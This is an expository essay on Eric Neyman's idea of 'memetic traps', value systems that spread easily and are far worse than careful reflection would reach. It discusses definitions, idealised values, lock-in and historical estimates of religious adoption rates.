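# Memetic traps: value systems that spread easily, hold their adopters, and are far worse than careful reflection would reach

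## What a memetic trap is

A memetic trap is a value system that a person is likely to adopt permanently once they have considered it, and that is far worse than the values they would have reached by careful reflection. This version of the idea comes from *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* (2024) by Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher at the Alignment Research Center. He wrote it in January 2024 as a memo for the Summit on Existential Security and later published it with minor revisions.

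A value system here means a set of views about what is good or worth pursuing that guides a person's or a society's choices. Examples include the moral teaching of a religion and utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Most people's value systems have no name, and few people could write theirs down. Value reflection means examining and sometimes revising such views in light of arguments, evidence and experience. Someone who reads about factory farms and thinks over what they read has done some value reflection, whether they then give up chicken or keep eating it.

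### The long reflection and lock-in

Neyman imagined a civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence (AI that is far more capable than people and shares their aims) and can now spread to other stars. The values it takes with it may shape everything it builds there.

Several philosophers think that a civilisation in this position should stop and think first. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a strategy in three phases, which *What is existential security* reproduces. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin is low and stays low. In the second phase, the Long Reflection, people work out the best use of their potential. They set about achieving it only in the third phase. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives suggested lengths for the second phase, from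 "centuries (or more)" to about a million years.

MacAskill gave the reasoning in two 2018 interviews, quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection*. People in the past held abominable moral views with great confidence. Aristotle was very clever and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good lives without it. It would be odd if the present were the first age free of mistakes on that scale, so MacAskill wants to keep options open while people look for them. He pictured perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compared this to the time a sensible person spends thinking before committing to a career. In a future of billions of years, 10,000 years is like a few minutes of a person's life. He thought that telling a superintelligent AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because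 it would close off the options that the reflection is meant to keep open.

Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have criticised the proposal. According to the EA Forum's summary, they argue that a civilisation could hardly eliminate nearly all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to inform. This seems a good objection to a timetable with two separate stages, but a weaker one to the advice to think hard before an irreversible step. *For A Deep Reflection*, a later essay in favour of the idea, concedes that nobody will freeze progress for 1,000 years to reflect, but argues that AI could fit more reflection into a few years than unaided humans would manage in that time. If that is right, people would also encounter new value systems much faster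 than anyone does today.

In a 2018 essay that *Quotes about the long reflection* also excerpts, Lukas Gloor wrote that nobody's main worry is a future in the hands of careful, well-meaning thinkers. He expected most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people get control. Neyman worries about what happens after they get it. In his scenario, the AI does what people want and they have time to think, but the reflection itself goes wrong.

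Reflection can go permanently wrong only if values can become fixed. This is usually called lock-in, a state in which values can no longer change or are very unlikely ever to. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares it to molten glass setting, since the glass takes any shape while hot and then hardens, whether beautiful or deformed. He thinks history shows a pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity, a claim that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* identifies as contentious. The technical case for lock-in does not depend on that reading of history. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could store a detailed specification of values indefinitely without loss and build institutions that pursue those values competently. If most of the world's economic and military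 powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. This argument is about what is feasible and does not estimate how likely anyone is to do it.

Lock-in need not be bad in itself. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill advises that if some values will lock in no matter what anyone does, people should push for ones that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". A memetic trap is lock-in on the scale of one mind. It doesn't require a world government, but it does require a value system that is good at winning people and keeping them.

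### Memes

The word "memetic" comes from "meme", which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief, that passes from mind to mind by imitation. He meant the parallel with genes seriously, in that variants people copy more often become more common, whether or not they benefit the people who carry them. In his 1993 essay "Viruses of the Mind", he went further and compared religious faith to a computer virus, which spreads because computers readily copy instructions, whatever the instructions are for. Aaron Lynch argued similarly in a 1996 book on the spread of beliefs that a belief may persist simply because it is effective at getting itself copied. Westenberg's *Why the Best Ideas Don't Always Win* credits Lynch with looking harder at the matter than Dawkins had.

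The comparison with viruses explains how an idea could spread for reasons unrelated to its worth. It doesn't show how often this happens, which is an empirical question, and plenty of ideas spread because they are true or because they make life better.

### The definitions

Neyman needed a standard against which to call a value system bad, and for this he imagined a "perfect" reflective process. His definition is loose, as he says himself. It is the sort of process that an outside observer of the universe would look at afterwards and find that nothing had gone wrong and that humanity had realised its full potential. Whether such a process exists, and whether it would have a single result, are disputed points that belong with the question of what counts as bad. Given the standard, the other definitions are exact. For a person P and a value system V:

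- V is **good** for P if it has at least half the worth of the values that P would hold at the end of the perfect reflective process.
- V is **bad** for P if it has at most 1% of the worth of those values.
- V is **viral** for P if merely considering V causes P to adopt V permanently with a likelihood above 50%. (The published text has "adopt P" here, an obvious slip.)
- V is a **trap** for P when it is bad and viral for that person at once.

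He also calls a person "informed" once they have considered a value system that is good for them, whether or not they adopt it. He uses the term to define when a society has explored widely enough, a goal that is in tension with avoiding traps.

Neyman defines a viral value system by what happens to people who consider it, but admits that his use of "consider" is somewhat slippery. He settles on entertaining an idea far enough that, if it is viral, one has a large chance of adopting it. Read strictly, this is circular. In practice one can avoid the circularity by fixing some ordinary level of exposure in advance, such as hearing the main arguments from a committed adherent, and asking what share of people then adopt the value system. The answer will depend on the level chosen, so a claim that a value system is viral is incomplete unless it specifies the exposure. A value system might win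 over hardly anyone who reads a one-page summary but most of those who spend a month with its followers.

A good value system is at least fifty times as good as the best bad one, and the definitions give no label to anything between 1% and 50%. Someone who settles for life on values worth 10% of what they could have reached has lost nine tenths of what was at stake, but by these definitions they have not fallen into a trap, however viral the value system was. Because the term covers only the most extreme losses, finding that a value system is not a trap is weak reassurance.

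The same holds for virality. Neyman notes that some ideas are viral enough to be a problem without being so viral that merely considering them locks a person in, and that these could account for a large loss of value in the far future. For example, if ten million people consider a bad value system and it permanently converts 30% of them, it ends up with three million adherents, even though it was not viral in the strict sense for a typical person who considered it. A true trap that permanently converts 60% of the one million people who consider it ends up with only 600,000.

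Neyman expects memetic traps to exist by default, because he thinks that some value systems are viral and that virality is a poor guide to goodness. He does not name any existing value system as a trap.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a value system called Ledger, whose adherents believe that only a complete record of the past is worth having and want to turn every available resource into archives. Ana has never heard of it. The perfect reflective process would lead her to values worth, say, 100 units, and Ledger is worth 0.5 on the same scale. Of the people who consider Ledger, 60% adopt it and never leave. If Ana is as likely as they are to do so, Ledger is a trap for her because it is both bad for her (0.5 is below the threshold of 1) and viral for her (60% is above the threshold of 50%).

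Suppose she would have reached the full 100 units without considering Ledger. Considering it gives her a 60% chance of ending at 0.5 and a 40% chance of going on as before, so her expected result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.3 units, a loss of about 60. Her expected result would be 40.6 if Ledger were worth 1 unit and 40 if it were worth nothing, so its exact worth makes little difference. Below the 1% line, how often people adopt a value system matters far more than its exact worth, unless it is actively harmful and worth less than nothing.

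The condition "if Ana is like the rest" matters because the definitions apply to one person at a time, while the 60% describes a crowd. The figure would be the same whether everyone who considers Ledger had a 60% risk of succumbing, or six people in ten were sure to succumb and the other four were immune. In the second case, Ledger is a trap only for the six. The standard for judging Ledger also varies between people. If Ben's perfect reflection would lead him to something very like Ledger, then Ledger is good for him, and its pull on him is not a concern.

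Some other invented cases show where the boundary runs.

| Value system | Worth, as a share of the standard | Share of those considering it who adopt it permanently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 0.5% | 60% | Trap |
| A viral good system | 70% | 60% | Viral and good |
| A viral middling system | 10% | 60% | Viral, neither good nor bad |
| A bad system that persuades nobody | 0.5% | 0% | Bad, not viral |
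| A widespread bad system that people often leave | 0.5% | 32% (80% adopt it, and 60% of those later leave) | Bad, not viral |

The viral good system has the same power over people as Ledger, so someone who refused to consider any system with a strong pull would reject both. The bad system that persuades nobody can still do harm if a government imposes it, but the remedy is then political, and people can read its arguments without special care.

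The last row is the most likely to mislead an observer. Suppose a million people consider each system. Soon afterwards, the leaky one has 800,000 adherents and Ledger has 600,000, so the leaky one would look more dangerous in a survey taken then. Decades later, the leaky one has kept 320,000 and Ledger still has all 600,000. A head count also includes people who hold a value system because their parents did or because the law once required it, and who may never have considered it in the relevant sense.

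### Epistemic black holes

*Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a similar idea. It was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The essay asks whether people with power would come to agree on what is good, given reasonably favourable conditions, and then lists "blockers", or ways a society might never reach such conditions. These include extinction, a future shaped by competition and selection rather than by anyone's choice, and wrong views that spread more easily among future people than the correct ones. On the last of these, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some ideas might be so potent that a person who merely considers them is highly likely to adopt them. They write that such ideas might also discourage any further change and become impossible to escape, "like epistemic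 black holes".

This is broadly a trap. The important difference is that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility about wrong *non-moral* views, meaning mistakes about how the world is. Someone with excellent values might be permanently convinced that a certain kind of digital mind feels nothing, when in fact it suffers, and could then act as badly as someone who knew about the suffering and did not care. Many value systems come with factual claims about God, history or human nature, so anyone judging them will often find both kinds of error together. But the passage is not evidence that value systems in particular can behave like this, and the essay gives no probability for it and no thresholds.

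MacAskill had commented on Neyman's memo, contributed some of its suggested remedies and encouraged its publication, so the two texts are better read as two stages of one conversation about the same concern than as independent discoveries.

### What a judge has to find out

Judging whether a value system is a trap requires asking how bad it is, how likely people who consider it are to adopt it, and how likely adopters are to keep it permanently. Neyman's definition of "viral" combines the last two into a single probability, but it helps to consider them separately because the evidence for each is different. Adoption rates can become clear within months, while it may take a lifetime to learn whether adopters ever leave, or longer if technology one day lets people fix their own values in place. The probability of permanent adoption is the chance that a person who considers the value system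 adopts it, multiplied by the chance that an adopter never leaves. Both chances must be above one half for the product to be above one half, but even that is not enough. If 70% of those who consider a value system adopt it, and 70% of adopters never leave, then only 49% adopt it permanently.

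## Deciding what counts as a bad value system

Applying Neyman's standard of perfect reflection requires deciding whose reflection counts, under what conditions it takes place, and how to measure the gap between two value systems. Neyman gives each person their own standard, specifies only that nothing goes wrong during reflection, and states his thresholds as percentages without defining the scale.

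### What "1% as good" means

A ranking cannot support a claim like "1% as good". If Ana ranks three futures, her ranking leaves open whether the middle one is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. She needs a cardinal scale, on which the size of a difference means something, and she needs a zero. (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is only the point where water freezes.)

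She also needs something to measure, and the obvious candidate is the future that people would create by acting on a value system. That future depends on how much they control, so a fair comparison gives both value systems the same resources. If Ledger's followers own one warehouse, their love of archives does hardly any harm, but if they owned a galaxy, they could waste nearly all of it.

A scale of value can be built from gambles, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to whole futures in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of another future F is the probability p at which F for certain is as good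 as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

Neyman uses the future that Ana's reflected values would create in place of the best feasible one. Ledger is bad for Ana if a 1% chance of that future and a 99% chance of extinction would be at least as good as the certainty of Ledger's future. This is a severe test, because many people who think their neighbours' values are badly mistaken would still refuse that gamble.

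The method works only if judgements about gambles meet four conditions. One must be able to compare any two prospects, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. No outcome may be infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. Some reasonable moral views break these conditions, for instance by treating certain futures as impossible to compare. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people today probably don't rank prospects in a way that meets all four. Such people may still be right to judge a value system "far worse", but a figure such as "1%" would be falsely precise.

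The comparison depends heavily on where zero is set. With extinction at zero, Ledger's future was worth 0.5 and Ana's reflected future 100, so Ledger's was 0.5% as good. Suppose the worst feasible future is worth −100 on that scale, and someone measures from there instead. Ledger's future is then worth 100.5 and Ana's 200, so Ledger's is 50.25% as good. That is enough to count as "good" in Neyman's sense, although neither future has changed.

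Percentages are even less reliable when the judge doesn't know which moral view reflection would support. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives within the solar system. They give it an illustrative value of 0.0001 on a view that counts value in proportion to resources, because nearly all of the universe goes unused, and 0.8 on two views that cap value. Values that aim at this utopia are therefore bad on the first view and good on the other two. A plain average of the three is 0.53, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Other ways of putting the views on a common scale can reverse a choice between a cautious policy and an ambitious one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not settle on a method. A judge would do better to report the result on each view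 than to rely on an average.

### Whose reflection, and what kind

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed the best-known version of idealised values in AI safety, as what a friendly AI should aim for. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with a diamond in one of two boxes. Fred wants the diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would give him box B, because Fred would choose it himself if he knew.

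Yudkowsky extended this from boxes to everything people value. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his formula, in which an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would then look for the desires that converge. Neyman's standard depends on one person's reflection, so the two can give different answers. Ledger may be good for Ben but have no place in humanity's volition if nearly everyone else would reject it on reflection. The personal standard suits someone advising Ben, but a government deciding what to teach children can hardly avoid using a collective one.

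Both standards assume that there is a fact about what people would want after reflecting. Carlsmith (2021) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it, which had been roughly his own best guess. Fred is an easy case for this view, because his goal is fixed and he lacks only a fact. Carlsmith also describes harder cases. Betty is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. Denny is about to buy a piano, but would give the $10,000 to a malaria charity if he pictured the lives at stake more vividly. To idealise Betty or Denny, we have to decide which of their attitudes should overrule the others, and no further fact about the world settles that.

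He contrasts people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a particular slot in its design. An engineer could make Clippy much more intelligent and then check that the slot still held the same words. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs. The idealisation is supposed to determine what their values are, so nobody can check whether it has preserved them.

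Carlsmith considers full information the most compelling candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it, but a fully informed person would need a mind vastly larger than a human one. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal, says that the result is probably not conscious, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a ridiculous mistake by comparison. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong. Two fully informed Joes might also want different things because they learned things in a different order.

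Letting the person's present attitudes choose the procedure also causes problems. These attitudes may conflict, and someone who was content with a terrible procedure could not be wrong about it. Letting their idealised attitudes choose is circular, because one must first decide how to idealise them. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either. If ten copies of Joe should think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years?

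This is a good objection to an exact standard, but it is weaker against rough judgements. Carlsmith allows that his possible idealised selves may agree on a good deal, and thinks that few would maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they can. A judge can therefore ask whether a value system would be judged bad under nearly all reasonable ways of reflecting. If the verdict depends on which books Ana read first, there may be no correct answer.

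### Realism and subjectivism

Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, reflection that went without error would presumably discover those facts, and Ana and Ben would share one standard. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. So if realism is true, the strangeness of a value system is poor evidence that it is bad. People may also avoid learning the correct view if moral beliefs necessarily motivate action, or learn it and carry on as before if they don't.

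Subjectivists hold that value depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest version, an outcome is better for Ana if and only if she prefers it, so she can't be mistaken about her own values. More plausible versions appeal to her idealised preferences, meaning those she would have after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people's idealised preferences to converge. They point to "free parameters" in ethics, which are choices that a broad theory leaves open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians and want as much pleasure as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences is best. If the best experiences are far better than nearly all the rest, a small disagreement could make each person's ideal future almost worthless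 to the other. The process of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far people are willing to move from their starting views.

People's agreement today is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done little of this reflection so far. Much of what people agree on, such as the value of health and wealth, is useful for almost any goal, so disagreements about final goals have had little chance to show.

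If subjectivism is true, one person's trap may be another's considered view, and this could be common. Someone who warns the public about Ledger is speaking only for people whose reflection would resemble Ana's. Some commenters on the essay replied that after reflecting they would still want other people to get what they want, which would narrow the gap between people's considered views. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison gives a reason not to count on such goodwill, but it doesn't show that reflection would destroy it.

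### The circularity problem

Someone caught in a memetic trap will usually say that their value system is good. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists and contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may see it as brainwashing but, after reading it, will see it as a source of insight. Almost any process that changes people's values can also leave them glad of the change, because they now judge it by their new values. Carlsmith therefore thinks this kind of approval is too easy to produce to show that the new values are good.

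Traps also threaten the use of careful reflection as the standard, because a reflection thorough enough to consider everything would consider traps too. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that one idea takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it, and is still in some sense wrong. Neyman rules this out by stipulating that nothing goes wrong during reflection. But falling into a trap is one way for reflection to go wrong, so the definitions are circular. Bad values are defined by where perfect reflection would lead, yet recognising perfect reflection requires already knowing which values are bad. A realist can say that an independent fact breaks the circle, though nobody can look it up, while a subjectivist has no such fact to appeal to.

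One option is to judge a change of values by how it happened rather than by the values the person ended up with. Neyman separates being convinced for good reasons, such as following an argument that seems sound, from being convinced because an idea exploits some flaw in the brain. A reader commenting on *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* doubted that anyone could list the valid mental moves in advance, because the space of possible values is so large. Carlsmith discusses a narrower test, which treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can convince people of anything. However, people come to love their home towns and families in much this way, since they would have loved others if they had grown up elsewhere. The test also misses the egoist novel, which may persuade people because of its content.

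Another commenter suggested looking for irreversibility instead of badness. This avoids the circularity, but it also counts a firm commitment to something good as a trap.

### Possible safeguards

Before Ana considers Ledger, she could say what kind of reflection she would trust, so that Ledger cannot have influenced her approval. But some people would approve a procedure that leads them into a trap, like the person in Carlsmith's example who is happy to look at "the whirling pixels". Approving a method is also different from approving all its results. An altruist who can predict that the novel will convert him may reasonably refuse to count the conversion as a discovery. Ana's advance approval is more useful if she also names some results that would make her doubt the method, such as no longer caring about her children.

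Agreement among people with different starting points is much weaker evidence for a view if they have all met the same viral idea than if they reasoned separately. Suppose ten groups from different moral traditions all consider Ledger, and it converts about 60% of each group. An observer might mistake this for moral convergence. A better test would include groups that never meet Ledger but could work out its main claims for themselves. If none of them do, the agreement among the other groups probably reflects Ledger's ability to win converts.

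People who have never considered Ledger can also judge it from outside, by checking its factual claims and seeing how its followers treat others. But they may not understand it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Judges who had never encountered galaxy Joe's ideas would probably reject them whether or not he was right. Since such judges are likely to err towards calling unfamiliar values bad, their approval should count for more than their disapproval.

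None of these safeguards removes the circularity, but they fall short for different reasons. If Ledger fails all of them, its followers' enthusiasm should count for little. If it passes them all, it could still be bad, but only in a way that Ana's earlier self, the separate groups and the outsiders all missed.

### If most value systems are bad anyway

"No Easy Eutopia" argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one factor makes the whole value low. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. In this example they place the best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile, which is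 worth about 0.48.

We can apply Neyman's thresholds to this model if we assume that perfect reflection leads to the best feasible future and that each value system produces one random future. With five factors, about 38% of value systems are bad, fewer than 2% are good, and some 60% are in between. With ten factors, about 77% are bad and 0.4% are good. Good value systems are rare in both cases, but most value systems are bad only if there are enough independent ways to go wrong.

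Other premises give harsher results. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could eventually affect some 20 billion galaxies. Even a civilisation that used all of them could fall far short if the best uses of resources are much better than most others. On views that put a low ceiling on value but count good and bad things separately, devoting as little as one part in 10²² of resources to bad things can lose more than half the value. The only plausible candidates the essay finds for an easygoing view subtract bads from goods before applying a low ceiling, and it argues that these have serious problems too.

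The main reason to resist this conclusion is that, if value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical. Someone who finds it absurd has reason to doubt that value is proportional to resources, and to think that ordinary decent values score well above 1%. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's best guess is that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of the value of the best feasible future. Most futures could still be bad, since a 7% chance of the best future and almost nothing otherwise would also average 7%.

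If the narrow-target argument is right, most people's present values are probably far below the standard, and so are the judge's. Refusing to consider anything new would then not protect them from having bad values. A trap does harm by taking away the chance to improve, so considering a bad value system and rejecting it does no harm. Suppose Ana's present values are worth 0.5, the same as Ledger, and that if she goes on reflecting she has a 20% chance of reaching the full 100 and otherwise stays where she is. Her expected result is 20.4. If she considers Ledger, which has a 60% chance of capturing her for good, it falls to about 8.5. She loses about 12 units, much less than the 60 in the earlier example, which assumed that she would otherwise reach the full 100.

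Viral values can also win over the people through whom a society might still do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a near-best future is for a minority with the right values to trade with everyone else. Forethought gives the example of environmentalists who keep the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. The minority could be as small as one person in a million. Bad values that are not viral can leave such a minority in place even if everyone else holds them, but traps shrink it. If each trap captures 60% of the people who consider it, independently of the others, only about one person in a million remains free after everyone has faced fifteen traps.

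## Estimating how readily people who consider a value system adopt it

In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman takes the billions of believers in Christianity and Islam as evidence that both religions are viral. He concedes that unequal power explains part of their spread, since Christian missionaries often had much more sophisticated technology than the people they preached to. But he thinks a significant part came from the religions' own ability to win people over, and he asks readers who know the subject how viral the two are.

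The number of people who follow a religion can't show whether it is viral in Neyman's sense. That number depends on how many people encountered the religion, what share of them adopted it, how many others each convert reached, and how many believers grew up in it. Only the share who adopted it is relevant to Neyman's sense. Most Christians and Muslims alive today had believing parents, so their numbers are largely evidence about what families pass on.

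### A growth formula

Suppose a value system has N adherents at the start of a year, and write:

- **c** for the number of new people each adherent gets to consider it during the year;
- **E** for the number who consider it through other channels, such as books, schools or a government campaign;
- **a** for the share of all these people who adopt it;
- **b** for the number of children per adherent who grow up in it and stay;
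- **ℓ** for the share of adherents who die or leave.

The number of adherents a year later is then

N + a(E + cN) + bN − ℓN.

If adherents do nearly all the recruiting, E is negligible and the yearly growth rate is g = ac + b − ℓ, so N adherents become N(1 + g)^t after t years. Turchin, who worked on religious conversion for his 2003 book *Historical Dynamics*, describes the idea behind such models as people converting people. Growth slows as the value system spreads, because adherents meet fewer outsiders. When N people in a population of P already believe, ac shrinks to roughly ac(1 − N/P).

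The growth rate depends on the product of a and c, so we can't work out either one from the growth rate alone. Suppose Ledger has 1,000 adherents and its births balance its losses. If each adherent gets two people a year to consider it and 3% of them adopt it, Ledger gains 60 adherents in the year. It also gains 60 if each adherent gets one person to consider it every ten years and 60% adopt it. Only in the second case could Ledger be viral in Neyman's sense.

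A strictly viral value system can also die out. If each adherent explains Ledger to one person in a lifetime, 60% of those people adopt it, and no children take it up, then 1,000 adherents leave 600 successors, who leave 360.

### Early Christianity

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark explained Christianity's spread through the Roman world by steady compound growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, earlier authorities had assumed giant mass conversions, since the Book of Acts describes some and it was hard to see how else a thousand people could become tens of millions in under 400 years. Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and growth of 40% a decade. After 31 decades, in 350, that gives 1,000 × 1.4³¹, or about 34 million. BibArch gives Stark's exact figure as 33,882,008, which is 56.5% of an empire of 60 million people.

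An increase of 40% a decade is only about 3.4% a year. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons) has grown at a similar pace in modern times, and its records are far better. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark 1998) lists 283,765 members in 1900 and 7,761,112 in 1990, or growth of 44% a decade, including children born to members.

If births among early Christians balanced deaths and departures, and each Christian got one new person a year to consider the faith, then 3.4% of those people had to adopt it to produce the reconstructed growth. A religion can therefore spread through an empire with an adoption rate about one-fifteenth of Neyman's threshold. The reconstruction does not establish that the rate was this low, because nobody recorded how many Romans considered the faith and rejected it. If a typical Christian got an outsider to consider the faith seriously only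 once in fifteen years, about 51% of those outsiders would have had to convert to produce the same growth.

The adoption rate also depends on how much exposure counts as considering a value system. If each encounter converted 3.4% of the remaining non-members, half would convert within twenty encounters. This calculation overestimates the missionaries' success, because someone who has refused ten times is probably harder to convince than someone hearing the message for the first time.

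Stark's inputs are very uncertain. Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, redraws the same curve and calls its figures "guesstimates, not facts". He also warns that "Christian" was a porous category. People who worshipped many gods were used to trying a strange one in a crisis, and church leaders could count occasional visitors as believers even if the visitors would not have called themselves that. Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, instead starts from about 20 followers soon after Jesus died and needs growth of 56% a decade, or only about 4.6% a year, to reach 6 million in 312. He doesn't think the rate was constant. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* quotes his book on an early burst of 300% a decade, which he thinks slowed sharply after the apostle Paul died. Even at 300% a decade, each Christian had to bring in only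 about one person every seven years.

The curve gives Neyman's claim about power some support but also shows its limits. On Hopkins's figures, there were about 7,400 Christians in the year 100, 210,000 in 200 and 6 million in 300. No emperor had yet taken their side, and Christians could not have forced anyone to join. Most of this growth came in the third century, when the state began to persecute Christian leaders across the empire. Roughly another 22 million people, more than two thirds of the total for 350, joined between 315 and 350, after the emperor Constantine had converted and the Church had allied itself with the state. By then a Roman could have had worldly reasons to convert. Since the curve assumes one growth rate throughout, it can't show how much difference the alliance made.

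### Chiefs, conquerors and cheap passage

A government can raise E by putting a value system in front of everyone. It can also raise a by rewarding adoption or punishing refusal, without making the value system any more persuasive. The early spread of Islam probably involved both. Muslim armies took Syria, Egypt and Persia within a few decades of Muhammad's death in 632, and non-Muslims there paid a special tax, yet most of the inhabitants seem to have taken generations or centuries to convert. Conquest explains how so many people came to meet Islam, but the slow conversion suggests that meeting it was seldom enough to make them adopt it.

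The Pacific is a better test, because missionaries took one religion to many separate societies. *Christianity spread faster in small, politically structured societies* (Watts and colleagues, 2018) compared how long conversion took in Austronesian societies, whose languages descend from a common ancestor. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?*, the study covered 70 societies, from tiny egalitarian communities to large, complex states such as Hawaii, and most converted in the 18th and 19th centuries. Christianity spread faster in societies with smaller populations and more political organisation. Social inequality had no reliable effect, which counts against the popular theory that Christianity spread by offering hope to the lowest classes.

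The result for political organisation fits a process reported by the NZ Herald, in which missionaries converted chiefs and the chiefs brought their people with them. This makes adoption rates hard to interpret. Suppose missionaries preach to the chiefs of ten islands, one chief converts, and his 1,000 subjects follow on his orders. A visitor to that island finds that everyone is Christian, although nine of the ten people who considered the religion turned it down. The result for population size may reflect the limited number of people missionaries could reach. If a few missionaries reach 100 people a year and convert 10 of them, they convert a tenth of a society of 100 but only a thousandth of a society of 10,000.

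Watts and colleagues measured how fast societies converted. They did not count the people who heard a missionary and refused, so we can't estimate a from their study. The study does show that a religion with much the same message can spread at very different speeds depending on who governs and how large the population is.

Material rewards can have a similar effect to power. The Mormon mission to Britain began in 1837. By 1850 the church had 30,747 members there, and another 9,437 had emigrated to America. Stark points out that Britain's poor often could not afford the rent that other churches charged for pews, while all Mormon seats were free. Many joined expecting the church to help them emigrate, and from 1849 a church fund lent them the fare. Stark thinks few were cynical opportunists, and many became devoted members once they reached Utah. So people can adopt a value system for the benefits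 and come to believe in it afterwards. Even with these attractions, members and emigrants together came to about a quarter of 1% of Britain's 17 million people.

### Counting the people who said no

The only direct way to estimate a is to count everyone who considered a value system, including those who turned it down. The sociologist Eileen Barker did this for the Unification Church, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon's movement, whose members the press called "Moonies". In the 1970s the press and many parents believed that the Church brainwashed recruits by methods nobody could resist. Barker, in *In God's Name*, describes how she turned this belief into a testable hypothesis. The Church controlled nearly everything at its residential weekend workshops. Guests had no contact with the outside world, could rarely talk to each other without a member present, and were likely to be accompanied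 even to the bathroom. If the environment alone decided the outcome, nearly all the guests should have joined.

About 90% of the more than one thousand guests Barker studied did not join. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reports that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. According to a 1984 review of her book in *The Spectator*, 10% of guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

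*The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reports Barker's results differently, with fewer than 25% joining for more than a week and 5% remaining full-time after one year. The lower figure for joining is more credible because it agrees with Barker's own account and with a separate study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), which followed people through a 21-day sequence of Unification workshops. In that study, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% finally joined. Visiting a Unification centre is a milder exposure than attending a workshop, and Iannaccone reports that fewer than one in 200 people who visited at least once were still in the movement two years later.

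In Barker's count, 4% of workshop guests became full-time members, less than a twelfth of the rate needed to meet Neyman's threshold, even though the guests were cut off from other influences. Some critics of the movement nonetheless thought 4% was remarkable for a brief workshop, since only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and those went home to their families and jobs. They have a fair point about how much the Church achieved in a short time.

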